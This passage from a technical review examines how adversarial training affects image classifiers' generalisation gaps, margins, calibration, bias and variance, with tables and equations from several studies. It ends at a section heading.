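- *C* and *k* describe the size of that region and its number of dimensions. Covering it takes (*C*/*r*)ᵏ balls.
- *v*ₘᵢₙ is the shortest distance to the decision boundary from any point in a ball that contains a training image.
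- σⁱₘᵢₙ is the smallest singular value of layer *i*, and *L* is the number of layers.
- *w_y* is the row of the last layer's matrix that produces the score for class *y*. The minimum is over all pairs of classes.
- *u*ₘᵢₙ combines these quantities into a lower limit on the margins in the balls that contain training images.
- *m* is the number of training images, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − η.

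The theorem also assumes that the margin falls steadily along the straight line from an image to the nearest point on the boundary.

The proof relies on a robust network giving the same answer everywhere in a ball. If that answer is wrong, the ramp loss is 1 throughout the ball, so a new image there has the same loss as a training image. If it is right, the two losses differ by at most the first term of the bound. The square-root term accounts for the chance that the training set contains too many images from some balls and too few from others.

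Robustness keeps the boundary away from the training images, which guarantees that *v*ₘᵢₙ is above zero. Without that guarantee, the first term could be 1, and the bound would be useless because ramp loss never exceeds 1. Robustness over a greater distance also allows larger balls, so fewer are needed, but Wen and colleagues treat the square root as a standard term with little bearing on their question.

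The bound is unlikely to give a useful number for a real network. If the smallest singular value were 0.9 in each of the 55 layers before the last, their product would be 0.003, which pushes the first term towards 1. The square root can be even larger. It exceeds 5 with 50,000 training images, 20 dimensions and balls whose radius is half of *C*.

### Smaller margins with smaller gaps

According to the bound, larger margins should mean a smaller gap, but in the experiments smaller margins came with smaller gaps. Wen and colleagues reply that the bound describes the worst case, whereas the experiments measure an average that nobody can calculate from theory. They accept that the bound may be loose, and say they used it to decide what to measure rather than to draw conclusions from it alone.

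That is a legitimate use of a bound, but it means the theorem does not support their explanation of the experiments. The experiments also measure the spread of all of each layer's singular values, while the theorem contains only the smallest. The type of loss matters even more, because under ramp loss a confident mistake adds no more loss than a hesitant one. The reduction that gives network B its lower test loss therefore could not occur.

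Margins in scores are also different from distances between images. An image's margin is roughly its distance from the boundary multiplied by how steeply the scores change along the way. If the margin falls by 20 per unit of distance and the boundary is 0.5 units away, the margin is 10. If adversarial training lowers the slope to 2 and pushes the boundary out to 1.5 units, the margin drops to 3, although the image is now three times as far from the boundary. When Wen and colleagues write that robustness concentrates images around the decision boundary, they are describing scores, so an attacker may still have to change the pixels more than before.

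High confidence does not reliably indicate a safe distance from the decision boundary in ordinary networks either. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sorted images by how easy they were to attack. Predictions were more likely to be overconfident on the easily attacked images, while average confidence closely matched accuracy on the images that were hardest to attack.

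### Rescaling the scores

Dividing all of a network's scores by the same positive number, called the temperature, changes its confidence but none of its answers. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and one below 1 raises it.

If there are only two classes, a temperature of 3 lowers network A's probability for the correct class on training images from 0.999 to 0.909. On test images, that probability falls from 0.99 to 0.82 where the network is right and rises from 0.001 to 0.09 where it is wrong. The loss gap shrinks from 0.70 to 0.32. Every margin shrinks to a third of its size, but the network makes the same mistakes and is no harder to fool.

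Smaller margins and a smaller loss gap are therefore not enough to explain a loss of accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (2020) argues that researchers must adjust each network's temperature before comparing the confidence of networks trained in different ways. Wen and colleagues compare unadjusted margins, so some of the crowding they found may only be a change of scale. Repeating the comparison after fitting a temperature to each network would show how much of the crowding is due to scale.

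Scale can also distort measurements of robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examined text classifiers that seemed robust partly because they were extremely confident. Adjusting the temperature significantly reduced their measured robustness.

### Confidence in other robust networks

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained models of the same designs. It also found that the robust models were generally less confident in both their right and their wrong answers, even on clean images. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because some of the robust models had extra training data and the ordinary ones did not.

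Lower confidence is an improvement only if it matches accuracy better. For example, a well-calibrated network is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It is calculated by grouping predictions by confidence, taking the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging these differences, weighted by group size.

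On clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training usually replaces slight overconfidence with underconfidence. *RobustBench* (2020) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 21% for models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, compared with 4% for an ordinary model. The best temperature for most of the robust models was below 1, so they were underconfident. Adjusting the temperature removed much, but not all, of the difference in ECE.

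One likely reason is that the network learns its confidence from attacked images. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026), an adversarially trained wide residual network classified 85.1% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 54.7% under a 20-step PGD attack. Confidence that matches the network's accuracy on attacked images is therefore too low for clean ones. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) argues that adversarial training mainly corrects overconfidence and neglects underconfidence. It proposes also training on images altered to make the network underconfident.

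Grabinski and colleagues report the opposite result for ECE on CIFAR-10, with an average of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 is hard to believe, because an overconfident network that is right 95% of the time can have an average confidence at most 5 points above its accuracy. Their finding about average confidence does not depend on this figure, and they also write that robust models are not always better calibrated on clean images.

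Two other studies found only small differences in calibration on clean images. In *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021), ECE on CIFAR-10 was 2.9% with ordinary training and 3.9% with ℓ∞ adversarial training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 pairs of ImageNet models and found a slightly higher calibration error in the adversarially trained ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Across all of its 326 models, robustness and calibration were not statistically significantly correlated.

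Robust networks look better calibrated on images degraded by noise, blur and similar faults. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* reports an ECE on such images of 16.6% for the ordinary network and 10.8% for the ℓ∞-trained one. But adjusting the ordinary network's temperature reduced its ECE almost as much, to 11.3%, without retraining. According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), networks tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar images, so a network that starts out underconfident may end up with about the right confidence on them.

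Lower confidence also does not seem to make a network's mistakes easier to detect on clean images. Researchers test this by measuring how often a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. For the network in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, this was true 86.8% of the time on clean images and 77.7% under attack. Grabinski and colleagues found that confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones about equally well in robust and ordinary networks on clean CIFAR images. Under PGD attacks, it remained useful only in the robust networks.

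### Making networks smoother directly

If smoothing causes the extra errors, other ways of making a network smoother should also lower its accuracy. One way is to penalise the network's Jacobian, which contains the derivative of each class score with respect to each pixel value. The Jacobian measures how sensitive the whole network is at a particular image, whereas the singular values of a weight matrix describe only one layer.

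Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, connect this penalty to adversarial training. For a small change δ in which no pixel value moves by more than ε, they approximate the loss by a straight line and obtain

$$\ell(x+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\nabla_x\ell(x)^{\top}\delta\ \le\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\lVert J(x)\rVert_{1,1}$$

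for cross-entropy, where the last term adds up the absolute values of all the derivatives in the Jacobian *J*. A penalty on that sum therefore limits, approximately, how much an attack can raise the loss. In their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, smaller Jacobians improved generalisation on both clean and attacked images. They also cite earlier work in which a Jacobian penalty increased margins. Smoothing evidently does not always crowd margins or reduce accuracy, although MNIST is a much easier task than CIFAR-10.

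The claim that smoothing makes networks robust has better support. Wen and colleagues cite two methods, one that penalises how sharply the loss curves around each training image and one that penalises how far it departs from a straight line. Both produce some robustness without standard adversarial training.

The results in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2020) make it less likely that networks become robust because each layer amplifies changes less. Liang and Huang measured layers' norms, which describe how much each layer can amplify a change, in networks from three kinds of adversarial training. The norms were similar to or larger than those in ordinary networks, and penalising large norms slightly reduced robustness in some cases. They also proved, under a mild assumption, that a robust network can be arbitrarily sensitive to changes at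 some inputs. A steep change in the scores does no harm if it happens far from any real image. Their results do not directly contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because they measured the size of the norms rather than the spread of the layers' singular values.

One experiment by Wen and colleagues comes close to testing their explanation, although they designed it to control the network's capacity. They trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 again, but reduced any singular value above 1 to 1 after every pass through the training set. The robust accuracies below are for a PGD attack of 8/255 and are calculated over all test images.

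| Training radius | Singular values | Clean test accuracy (%) | Loss gap | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Uncapped | 88.86 | 0.669 | 58.6 |
| | Capped at 1 | 90.47 | 0.224 | 52.4 |
| 8/255 | Uncapped | 87.51 | 0.606 | 57.1 |
| | Capped at 1 | 88.87 | 0.194 | 62.2 |
| 16/255 | Uncapped | 84.89 | 0.545 | 61.3 |
| | Capped at 1 | 85.82 | 0.168 | 65.2 |

At every radius, the cap shrank the loss gap by about two thirds and raised clean accuracy by roughly 1 to 1.6 points, which suggests that limiting amplification does not in itself reduce accuracy. Raising the training radius from 4/255 to 16/255 still lowered clean accuracy by 4.7 points with the cap, compared with 4.0 points without it, so something about training at a larger radius reduces accuracy even when no layer can amplify a change. These results are not conclusive, because a cap limits the largest singular values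 without necessarily evening out the rest, and Wen and colleagues do not report the margins of the capped networks.

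## When the gap grows: network capacity, bias and variance

Adversarial training can also widen the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports a gap of 6 percentage points for an ordinarily trained network and 16 points for an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports gaps of 10 and 26 points for another type of network. The networks in both papers fitted nearly all their clean training images, whereas the Tiny-ImageNet networks of Wen and colleagues did not, which largely explains why the gap moved in opposite directions.

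### Error gaps under three robust training methods

Yang and colleagues compared ordinary training with PGD adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training (RST). In TRADES, a weight β controls the penalty for changes in the network's output under attack. RST minimises a weighted sum of the losses on clean and attacked images, with a larger λ giving more weight to the attacked ones. They also tried gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, and locally linear regularisation, which penalises departures of the loss from a straight line around each image.

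The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percentages and percentage points. The attack limit was 0.031, or about 8/255, and robust accuracy was measured against a ten-step PGD attack.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Error gap | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.00 | 93.81 | 6.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularisation | 94.90 | 80.74 | 14.16 | 21.32 | 3.94 |
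| Locally linear regularisation | 100.00 | 91.44 | 8.56 | 22.05 | 4.50 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 99.73 | 83.87 | 15.86 | 41.75 | 43.54 |
| PGD | 99.84 | 83.51 | 16.33 | 43.51 | 49.94 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 99.76 | 84.96 | 14.80 | 43.66 | 44.60 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 99.78 | 85.55 | 14.23 | 46.63 | 47.67 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.93 | 84.46 | 14.47 | 48.58 | 42.65 |

The PGD network misclassified 16.49% of the clean test images and 0.16% of the clean training images, so its error gap was almost as large as its test error. Its robust gap was three times as large as its error gap. Under attack, it classified 93.5% of the training images correctly, but only 43.5% of the test images.

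Yang and colleagues conclude that the three most robust methods generalise poorly and the others much better. Gradient regularisation is an exception on CIFAR-10, where it had about the same error gap as TRADES but less than half the robust accuracy.

Yang and colleagues also measured how smooth each network was. For every test image, they searched within the attack limit for the largest change in the network's output relative to the change in the pixels, then averaged the results. The average was 426 for the ordinary network and 26 for the PGD network. In linear classifiers, this kind of smoothness leads to larger margins and better generalisation, so they found it striking that the smoother neural networks had larger generalisation gaps.

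However, smoothness alone can't explain the lost accuracy, at least among networks that are already fairly robust. Raising β from 1 to 6 in TRADES made the network smoother, cutting its measured sensitivity from 28.0 to 13.1, but test accuracy fell by only half a point.

### What dropout changed

Yang and colleagues then tried to shrink the gaps with dropout, a common remedy for overfitting that switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. This stops the network from relying too heavily on particular combinations of units. They used a dropout rate of 0.5 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house-number digits, and 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives the result without dropout, then with it.

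| SVHN | Test accuracy | Error gap | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85 → 96.66 | 4.15 → 3.34 | 2.66 → 1.52 | 0.87 → 1.22 |
| PGD | 91.68 → 93.05 | 5.11 → −0.14 | 54.17 → 57.90 | 25.74 → 6.48 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 92.39 → 95.19 | 6.86 → 1.90 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 36.02 → 11.30 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 91.85 → 94.10 | 7.48 → 0.48 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 33.33 → 7.91 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 5.35 → 0.45 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 23.88 → 5.97 |

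| CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Error gap | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.51 → 85.20 | 16.33 → 14.51 | 43.51 → 43.07 | 49.94 → 44.05 |
| RST, λ = 2 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 15.86 → 14.00 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 43.54 → 33.07 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 14.23 → 12.59 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 47.67 → 35.03 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 14.47 → 11.91 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 42.65 → 26.49 |

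Dropout narrowed both gaps and raised clean test accuracy for every robust method on both datasets. On SVHN, however, the gaps narrowed mostly because training results got worse. The PGD network's error gap shrank by 5.25 points, of which 3.88 came from lower training accuracy and 1.37 from higher test accuracy. RST was the exception, with more than half of the reduction coming from higher test accuracy.

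On CIFAR-10, the gaps shrank less, but for PGD and RST nearly all of the reduction came from higher accuracy on clean test images. With TRADES at β = 6, however, the gap fell by 2.56 points while test accuracy rose by only 0.23.

The robust gap is an even less reliable sign of progress. With dropout, RST's robust gap on CIFAR-10 shrank by more than 10 points, but its robust test accuracy fell by 1.5 points. The gap shrank because dropout made the network much worse at classifying attacked training images.

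Dropout recovered only part of the lost accuracy. With dropout, the most accurate robust network on CIFAR-10 reached 86.4%, compared with 93.9% for the ordinary one. On SVHN, the difference was only 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to shortcomings in current training methods, partly because they found that the classes in these datasets are further apart than the attacks can move an image.

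### Clean and robust gaps in VGG-19

Xiao and colleagues measured all four combinations of ordinary or adversarial training with clean or attacked images. They trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier without the shortcut connections of a residual network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the data. Adversarial training used a radius of 8/255 and 20 PGD steps, and the final test used 40 steps.

| Training | Images | Training error (%) | Test error (%) | Gap (points) |
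|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Clean | 0 | 10.45 | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | Attacked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Adversarial | Clean | 0 | 26.34 | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 0.02 | 58.92 | 58.90 |

The ordinary network had no robust gap because the attack succeeded on every training and test image. In the other three rows, training error was practically zero, so the gap was practically equal to the test error. The adversarially trained network made two and a half times as many mistakes on clean test images as the ordinary one, so its error gap was two and a half times as large.

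To explain these gaps, Xiao and colleagues use a bound based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions that a type of network can represent are able to match random labels. Their adversarial version uses the worst loss that an attacker can cause on each image. For a fully connected network that separates two classes, they prove that

$$\text{adversarial Rademacher complexity}\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\,\sqrt{l\log l}\,\prod_{j=1}^{l}M_j}{\sqrt{n}}\right)$$

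Here *B* is the largest size of any input, *h* the width of the network, *l* its number of layers and *n* the number of training images. *Mⱼ* is a limit on the Frobenius norm of layer *j* (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). Higher complexity allows a larger robust gap. With several classes, the bound is also divided by a margin γ, so a smaller margin gives a larger bound.

The attack limit ε appears in the formula, but the weights matter too. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the product of the layers' norms divided by the training margin was consistently larger after adversarial training. Xiao and colleagues say these larger norms explain why the clean error gap rose from 10.45 to 26.34 points. They suspect that a network with small weights can't fit the attacked training images, which pushes training towards solutions with large weights that generalise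 poorly.

The bound does not establish this. Its value for the CIFAR-10 networks exceeds 10⁹, while a gap in error rates can never exceed 1, so it doesn't constrain the actual gap. The remaining evidence is a correlation between weight norms and gaps. Increasing the weight decay reduced both the norms and the robust gap, but it also raised training error, and at 0.01 training failed completely. As with dropout, the gap shrank partly because the networks fit the training images less well.

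### How capacity changes the direction of the gap

The error gap is test error minus training error. An interpolating network has no training error, so its gap equals its test error. The gap can shrink while test error rises only if the network no longer fits all its training images.

Yang and colleagues report both cases, although they emphasise the large gaps. The next table shows what happened when they raised β from 1 to 6 in TRADES. The attack limit was 0.1 on MNIST and 0.005 (about 1.3/255) on Restricted ImageNet, which contains images from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

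| Dataset and network | Training error (%) | Error gap (points) | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.19 → 2.50 | 0.55 → −0.04 | 0.74 → 2.46 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.04 → 0.39 | 0.38 → 0.02 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 2.61 → 6.66 | 5.13 → 4.42 | 7.73 → 11.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.24 → 1.07 | 14.80 → 14.47 | 15.04 → 15.54 |

On Restricted ImageNet and with the smaller MNIST network, the gap shrank while test error rose, as on Tiny-ImageNet. The two MNIST networks use the same data but differ in size. The smaller one lost its gap entirely and made more than three times as many test errors, whereas the larger one lost nearly all of its gap without losing test accuracy. The gap shrank by a similar amount in both, so we can't tell from the reduction alone which network got worse.

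Wen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 allow a similar comparison, because they capped ResNet-56's singular values at several limits. A larger training radius widened the error gap when the cap was loose but narrowed it when the cap was tight. The loss gap shrank as the training radius grew at every limit.

| Singular values | Training radius | Training error (%) | Error gap (points) | Test error (%) |
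|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 4/255 | 0.49 | 10.65 | 11.14 |
| | 16/255 | 4.03 | 11.08 | 15.11 |
| Capped at 1 | 4/255 | 3.09 | 6.44 | 9.53 |
| | 16/255 | 9.42 | 4.76 | 14.18 |

The generalisation gap barely changed in the network without the cap. In the most constrained network, it fell from 6.44 to 4.76 points because training error rose by more than 6 points. Both networks lost a similar amount of test accuracy, so capacity had little effect on the number of extra test errors, though it did affect whether training errors increased too.

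Wen and colleagues similarly conclude that extra capacity lets a robust network fit its training images again but does not restore its performance on new ones. Their results for the larger ResNet-110 support this. The MNIST result shows that extra capacity can sometimes prevent this drop in performance altogether, but MNIST is a far easier dataset.

### Splitting test error into bias and variance

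A network that interpolates and still makes many test errors appears to have overfitted. Overfitting usually means that the network has learned accidents of its particular training set, in which case a network trained on different images should make different mistakes. The bias-variance decomposition tests this by comparing networks trained on different samples:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f_T(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{risk}}\;=\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-\bar f(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f_T(x)-\bar f(x)\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

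Here *f_T*(*x*) is the list of class probabilities that a network trained on the set *T* gives for image *x*. The label *y* is a list of the same length, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The average prediction over all possible training sets is *f̄*(*x*), and 𝔼 is the average over test images and training sets. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the networks' predictions, and variance is the error due to differences among those predictions.

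Suppose there are two classes and a training method produces one of two networks with equal probability. For some image, one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3. The risks are 0.02 and 0.98, for an average of 0.50. The average prediction is 0.6, so

$$\text{bias}=0.4^2+0.4^2=0.32,\qquad \text{variance}=0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$$

If both networks had given the correct class 0.5, the risk would also have been 0.50, but all of it bias. Averaging the two networks would reduce the risk in the first situation but not in the second.

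Adversarial training could plausibly have raised or lowered variance. If it acts as regularisation, it should raise bias and lower variance. But if it makes the network fit a more jagged boundary around the boxes that surround the training images, variance should rise, because that boundary should depend more on the particular images.

Yu and colleagues set out to decide between these two accounts. They split each training set into two halves, trained a network on each, and estimated bias and variance from the networks' predictions on the test images. Each CIFAR-10 network therefore saw only 25,000 images. They used these networks and training radii:

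| Dataset | Network | Training radii |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, a 28-layer wide residual network | 0 to 20/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network | 0 to 16/255 |
| ImageNet10, ten classes from ImageNet | ResNet-18, another 18-layer residual network | 0 to 16/255 |

Training lasted 200 passes, with a weight decay of 0.0005.

### Bias rises while variance peaks

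The results were similar on all three datasets. Bias rose steadily with the training radius and made up most of the risk. Variance rose to a peak and then fell, so neither account was right about the whole range.

The peak came near the point where the network could no longer fit the attacked training images. Yu and colleagues call this the robust interpolation threshold and define it as the smallest radius at which robust training error exceeds 2%. They found the same pattern with ℓ2 attacks and when they split the cross-entropy loss, instead of the squared error, into bias and variance.

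Other researchers had found a similar peak in variance when they varied the width of the network in ordinary training. Very narrow networks have low variance because they cannot fit the details of any training set. Very wide networks also have low variance, and the peak lies in between, where the network can only just fit its training images. A larger training radius makes those images harder to fit, so it has much the same effect as narrowing the network.

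A network can pass the robust interpolation threshold long before it misclassifies many clean training images. The PGD network of Yang and colleagues misclassified about 6.5% of the attacked CIFAR-10 training images but only 0.16% of the clean ones. By the 2% rule it was past the threshold, yet its clean error gap was still almost equal to its test error. Lower variance therefore does not immediately shrink the error gap. The gap can fall substantially only when test error falls or the network starts to misclassify more clean training images.

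On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, the ordinary network of Wen and colleagues already misclassified a fifth of its training images, so by those figures it was past the threshold at radius zero. If the pattern holds there, each increase in the radius should have raised bias and lowered variance, as in the classic account of regularisation. Their results are consistent with this but do not confirm it, because Wen and colleagues did not measure bias or variance.

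Training on half the data probably increases the radius at which a network reaches the threshold, because 25,000 images are easier to fit than 50,000. Networks trained on fewer images per class also tend to be less accurate and to depend more on which images are in their sample. Bias and variance may therefore differ in size for networks trained on all the images, even if the curves have the same shape.

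### Large bias at zero training error

A model with high bias normally fits its training data poorly. A straight line fitted to points on a curve misses many of them, and it misses in much the same way whichever points it is fitted to. A very flexible curve can pass through every point, but it also fits the noise and changes shape with each new sample. Zero training error therefore usually indicates low bias and high variance.

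Adversarially trained networks have high bias even though they fit nearly every attacked training image. Networks trained on separate halves of the data tend to make the same errors on the same test images. Yu and colleagues infer that adversarial training imposes strong implicit regularisation, meaning that it favours certain solutions among the many that fit the training set equally well. They do not identify what those solutions have in common.

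This changes how to interpret the large gaps that Yang and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues measured. An interpolating network's gap equals its test error, whether that error comes from bias or variance, so a large gap does not necessarily mean that the network failed to generalise from a particular sample. If most of the error is bias, remedies that reduce variance, such as averaging several networks, can remove only a small part of it.

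Some of the measured bias may come from low confidence instead of wrong answers. A two-class network that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 makes no mistakes but has a bias of 0.32. Robust networks are usually less confident than ordinary ones on clean images, so their bias would rise somewhat even if their answers stayed the same. Decomposing the cross-entropy loss has the same problem, because cross-entropy also depends on confidence. Test error did rise with the radius in these experiments, so low confidence is not the whole explanation. Repeating the decomposition after adjusting each network's temperature would show how much of the bias comes from low confidence.

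### Which simple models reproduce the pattern

Yu and colleagues used the bias and variance curves to test simpler explanations of adversarial training. If a simplified model leaves out something essential, its bias or variance may change with the radius differently than in actual adversarial training. Bias was the larger term in every setting below, so the comparison depends on the curves' other properties.

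| Setting | Bias rises steadily | Variance rises, then falls | Variance peaks near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on photographs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh random noise at every training step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random noise added once, before training | Yes | No | No |
| Boxes in up to 5 dimensions | Yes | No | No |
| Boxes in 10 or more dimensions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
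| Logistic regression | Approximately | Yes | Yes |

The noise experiments replaced the attack with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images. When the noise was new at every training step, as in randomised smoothing, bias and variance behaved as they did in adversarial training. The pattern therefore does not require perturbations chosen to exploit the network's weaknesses.

When Yu and colleagues added the noise only once, variance rose throughout. A network can memorise a fixed set of noisy images, but with fresh noise it has to give the right answer across a region around each image, which is closer to what adversarial training requires. This plausibly explains the difference, though the experiment does not isolate it.

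Researchers often use the box model to explain why robust classifiers are less accurate. Yu and colleagues drew 20 random training points from a square and labelled them by which side of the diagonal they were on, leaving an empty band between the two classes. They trained a small neural network to give the whole box around each point the same label as the point. Networks trained on two different sets of points had jagged boundaries that avoided nearly all the boxes but differed greatly from each other. Variance therefore kept rising as the boxes grew, whereas with photographs it had risen and then fallen.

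In a 20-dimensional version with 200 training points, variance rose and then fell. The difference may arise partly because the same box size is a stronger requirement in more dimensions. Moving every coordinate by ε can bring a point √*d* × ε closer to the other class in *d* dimensions, which is 1.4ε in two dimensions and 4.5ε in 20. A CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions, so a flat drawing may be quite misleading. The drawing correctly shows that robust boundaries can be more complicated, but it wrongly suggests that this makes robust networks disagree more and more as the radius grows.

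Logistic regression is far simpler than a neural network, because it classifies by a weighted sum of the inputs. The worst attack can also be calculated exactly. For a label *y* of +1 or −1, weights *θ* and an ℓ2 limit of ε, the adversarial loss is

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\langle x+\delta,\theta\rangle}\big)=\log\!\big(1+e^{-y\langle x,\theta\rangle+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2}\big)$$

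The attacker shifts the input directly against the weights, which lowers the score for the correct class by ε times their length.

Yu and colleagues tried this on two artificial datasets with 100 dimensions. One had 100 training points in two overlapping clouds. The other had 150 training points and one input feature that matched the label 95% of the time and was hard for an attacker to change. On both, variance peaked at the threshold and bias was larger than variance, but bias fell slightly before rising. They suggest that a small radius does no harm on these data because the best possible classifier is linear, whereas even a small radius can distort a deep network's decision boundary.

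These comparisons are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. The two-dimensional box and the fixed noise do not match the variance curve, so neither is a good stand-in for adversarial training on photographs. Logistic regression matches most of the pattern, so the pattern does not depend on a network's many layers. But robust image classifiers may still make their extra mistakes for a different reason than a linear classifier on artificial data does.

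### Which remedies reduce bias

If bias is the main problem, a remedy that leaves it unchanged can help only to a limited extent. Yu and colleagues tested several known ways to improve adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, using a range of radii for early stopping and 8/255 for the other changes.

| Change to training | Effect on bias | Effect on variance |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping after 100 of 200 passes | Slight increase | Decrease |
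| Widening the network | Little change beyond a certain width | Decrease |
| Adding unlabelled images | Decrease | Decrease |
| Starting from an adversarially pre-trained network | Decrease | Smaller effect |

Early stopping lowered the overall risk at small radii, entirely by reducing variance. It also moved the variance peak to a smaller radius, but the peak still coincided with the interpolation threshold. At large radii, variance is already low, so early stopping can reduce it only a little.

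Yu and colleagues tested the effect of width by multiplying the number of channels in a 28-layer network by factors from 1 to 20. A wider network can fit more of the attacked training images, but past a certain point, extra width barely lowered the bias. This agrees with the small difference in test accuracy between ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 in Wen and colleagues' experiments, though those networks differ in depth, not width.

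Unlabelled images and pre-training each lowered the bias, and combining them lowered it further and gave a smaller clean test error. On attacked images, pre-training again mainly reduced bias, while unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance. Both methods add information from more images, which suggests that the bias is at least partly due to a lack of data and is not inherent in robust classification. Yu and colleagues also expect deeper networks to have lower bias, as in ordinary training, but did not test depth.

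## Overfitting to adversarial examples

Adversarially trained networks classify attacked training images much more accurately than attacked test images, and this gap is usually far larger than the gap on clean images. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 until it fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly. It classified only 47% of the attacked test images correctly, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. (The paper prints 87% as the error, evidently by mistake.) The gap between training and test accuracy was therefore at most 13 points on clean images and about 50 points on attacked ones. The VGG-19 network of Xiao and colleagues had an even larger gap on attacked images, 58.90 points.

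Adversarial training does not always produce a large gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. On MNIST, Schmidt and colleagues reached about 90% robust accuracy with only a small gap.

### Robust learning can need more data

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 has too few images for robust learning, and they proved that such a shortage can occur in a very simple model. An "image" *x* in this model is a list of *d* numbers, and its label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The numbers follow a bell curve around *y* times a fixed vector *θ**, which the learner does not know:

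$$x\sim\mathcal N\big(y\,\theta^{*},\,\sigma^2 I\big),\qquad \lVert\theta^{*}\rVert_2=\sqrt d,\qquad \sigma\le c\,d^{1/4}$$

The entries of *θ** have a typical size of 1, and the noise σ in each coordinate of an example can be much larger. Even so, ordinary learning needs only one labelled example, because a classifier whose weights are that example multiplied by its label *y* has, with high probability, an error rate of at most 1%.

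For an attacker who can shift every number by a fixed ε, the number of examples *n* that a learner needs lies within these limits, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are constants:

$$\frac{c_1}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}\ \le\ c_2$$

Robust learning therefore takes about √*d* times as many examples as ordinary learning, ignoring a logarithmic factor. With fewer examples than the lower bound, the expected robust error is at least about 50% for any learning algorithm. For a CIFAR image, √*d* is about 55, but this is not an estimate of the ratio for CIFAR-10 because the constants in the bounds are unspecified.

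The √*d* comes from noise in the learned weights. With one example, each weight contains noise of about *d*^(1/4). On a clean input, this noise mostly cancels out across the *d* numbers, while the contributions of *θ** add up to about *d*. An attacker stops the noise from cancelling by shifting every number against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by roughly ε × *d* × *d*^(1/4). Averaging *n* examples divides the noise by √*n*, so the drop in score falls below *d* once *n* exceeds about ε²√*d*.

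A robust classifier exists in this model, since *θ** would serve as good weights, but the learner has too few examples to find it.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every input is +1 or −1 before the attack. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust, but rounding each input back to +1 or −1 removes that need, because a small shift cannot change the sign. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, which may explain why its robust generalisation gap is small. When Schmidt and colleagues trained on subsets of SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer training examples than robust accuracy did.

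### Robust accuracy falls late in training

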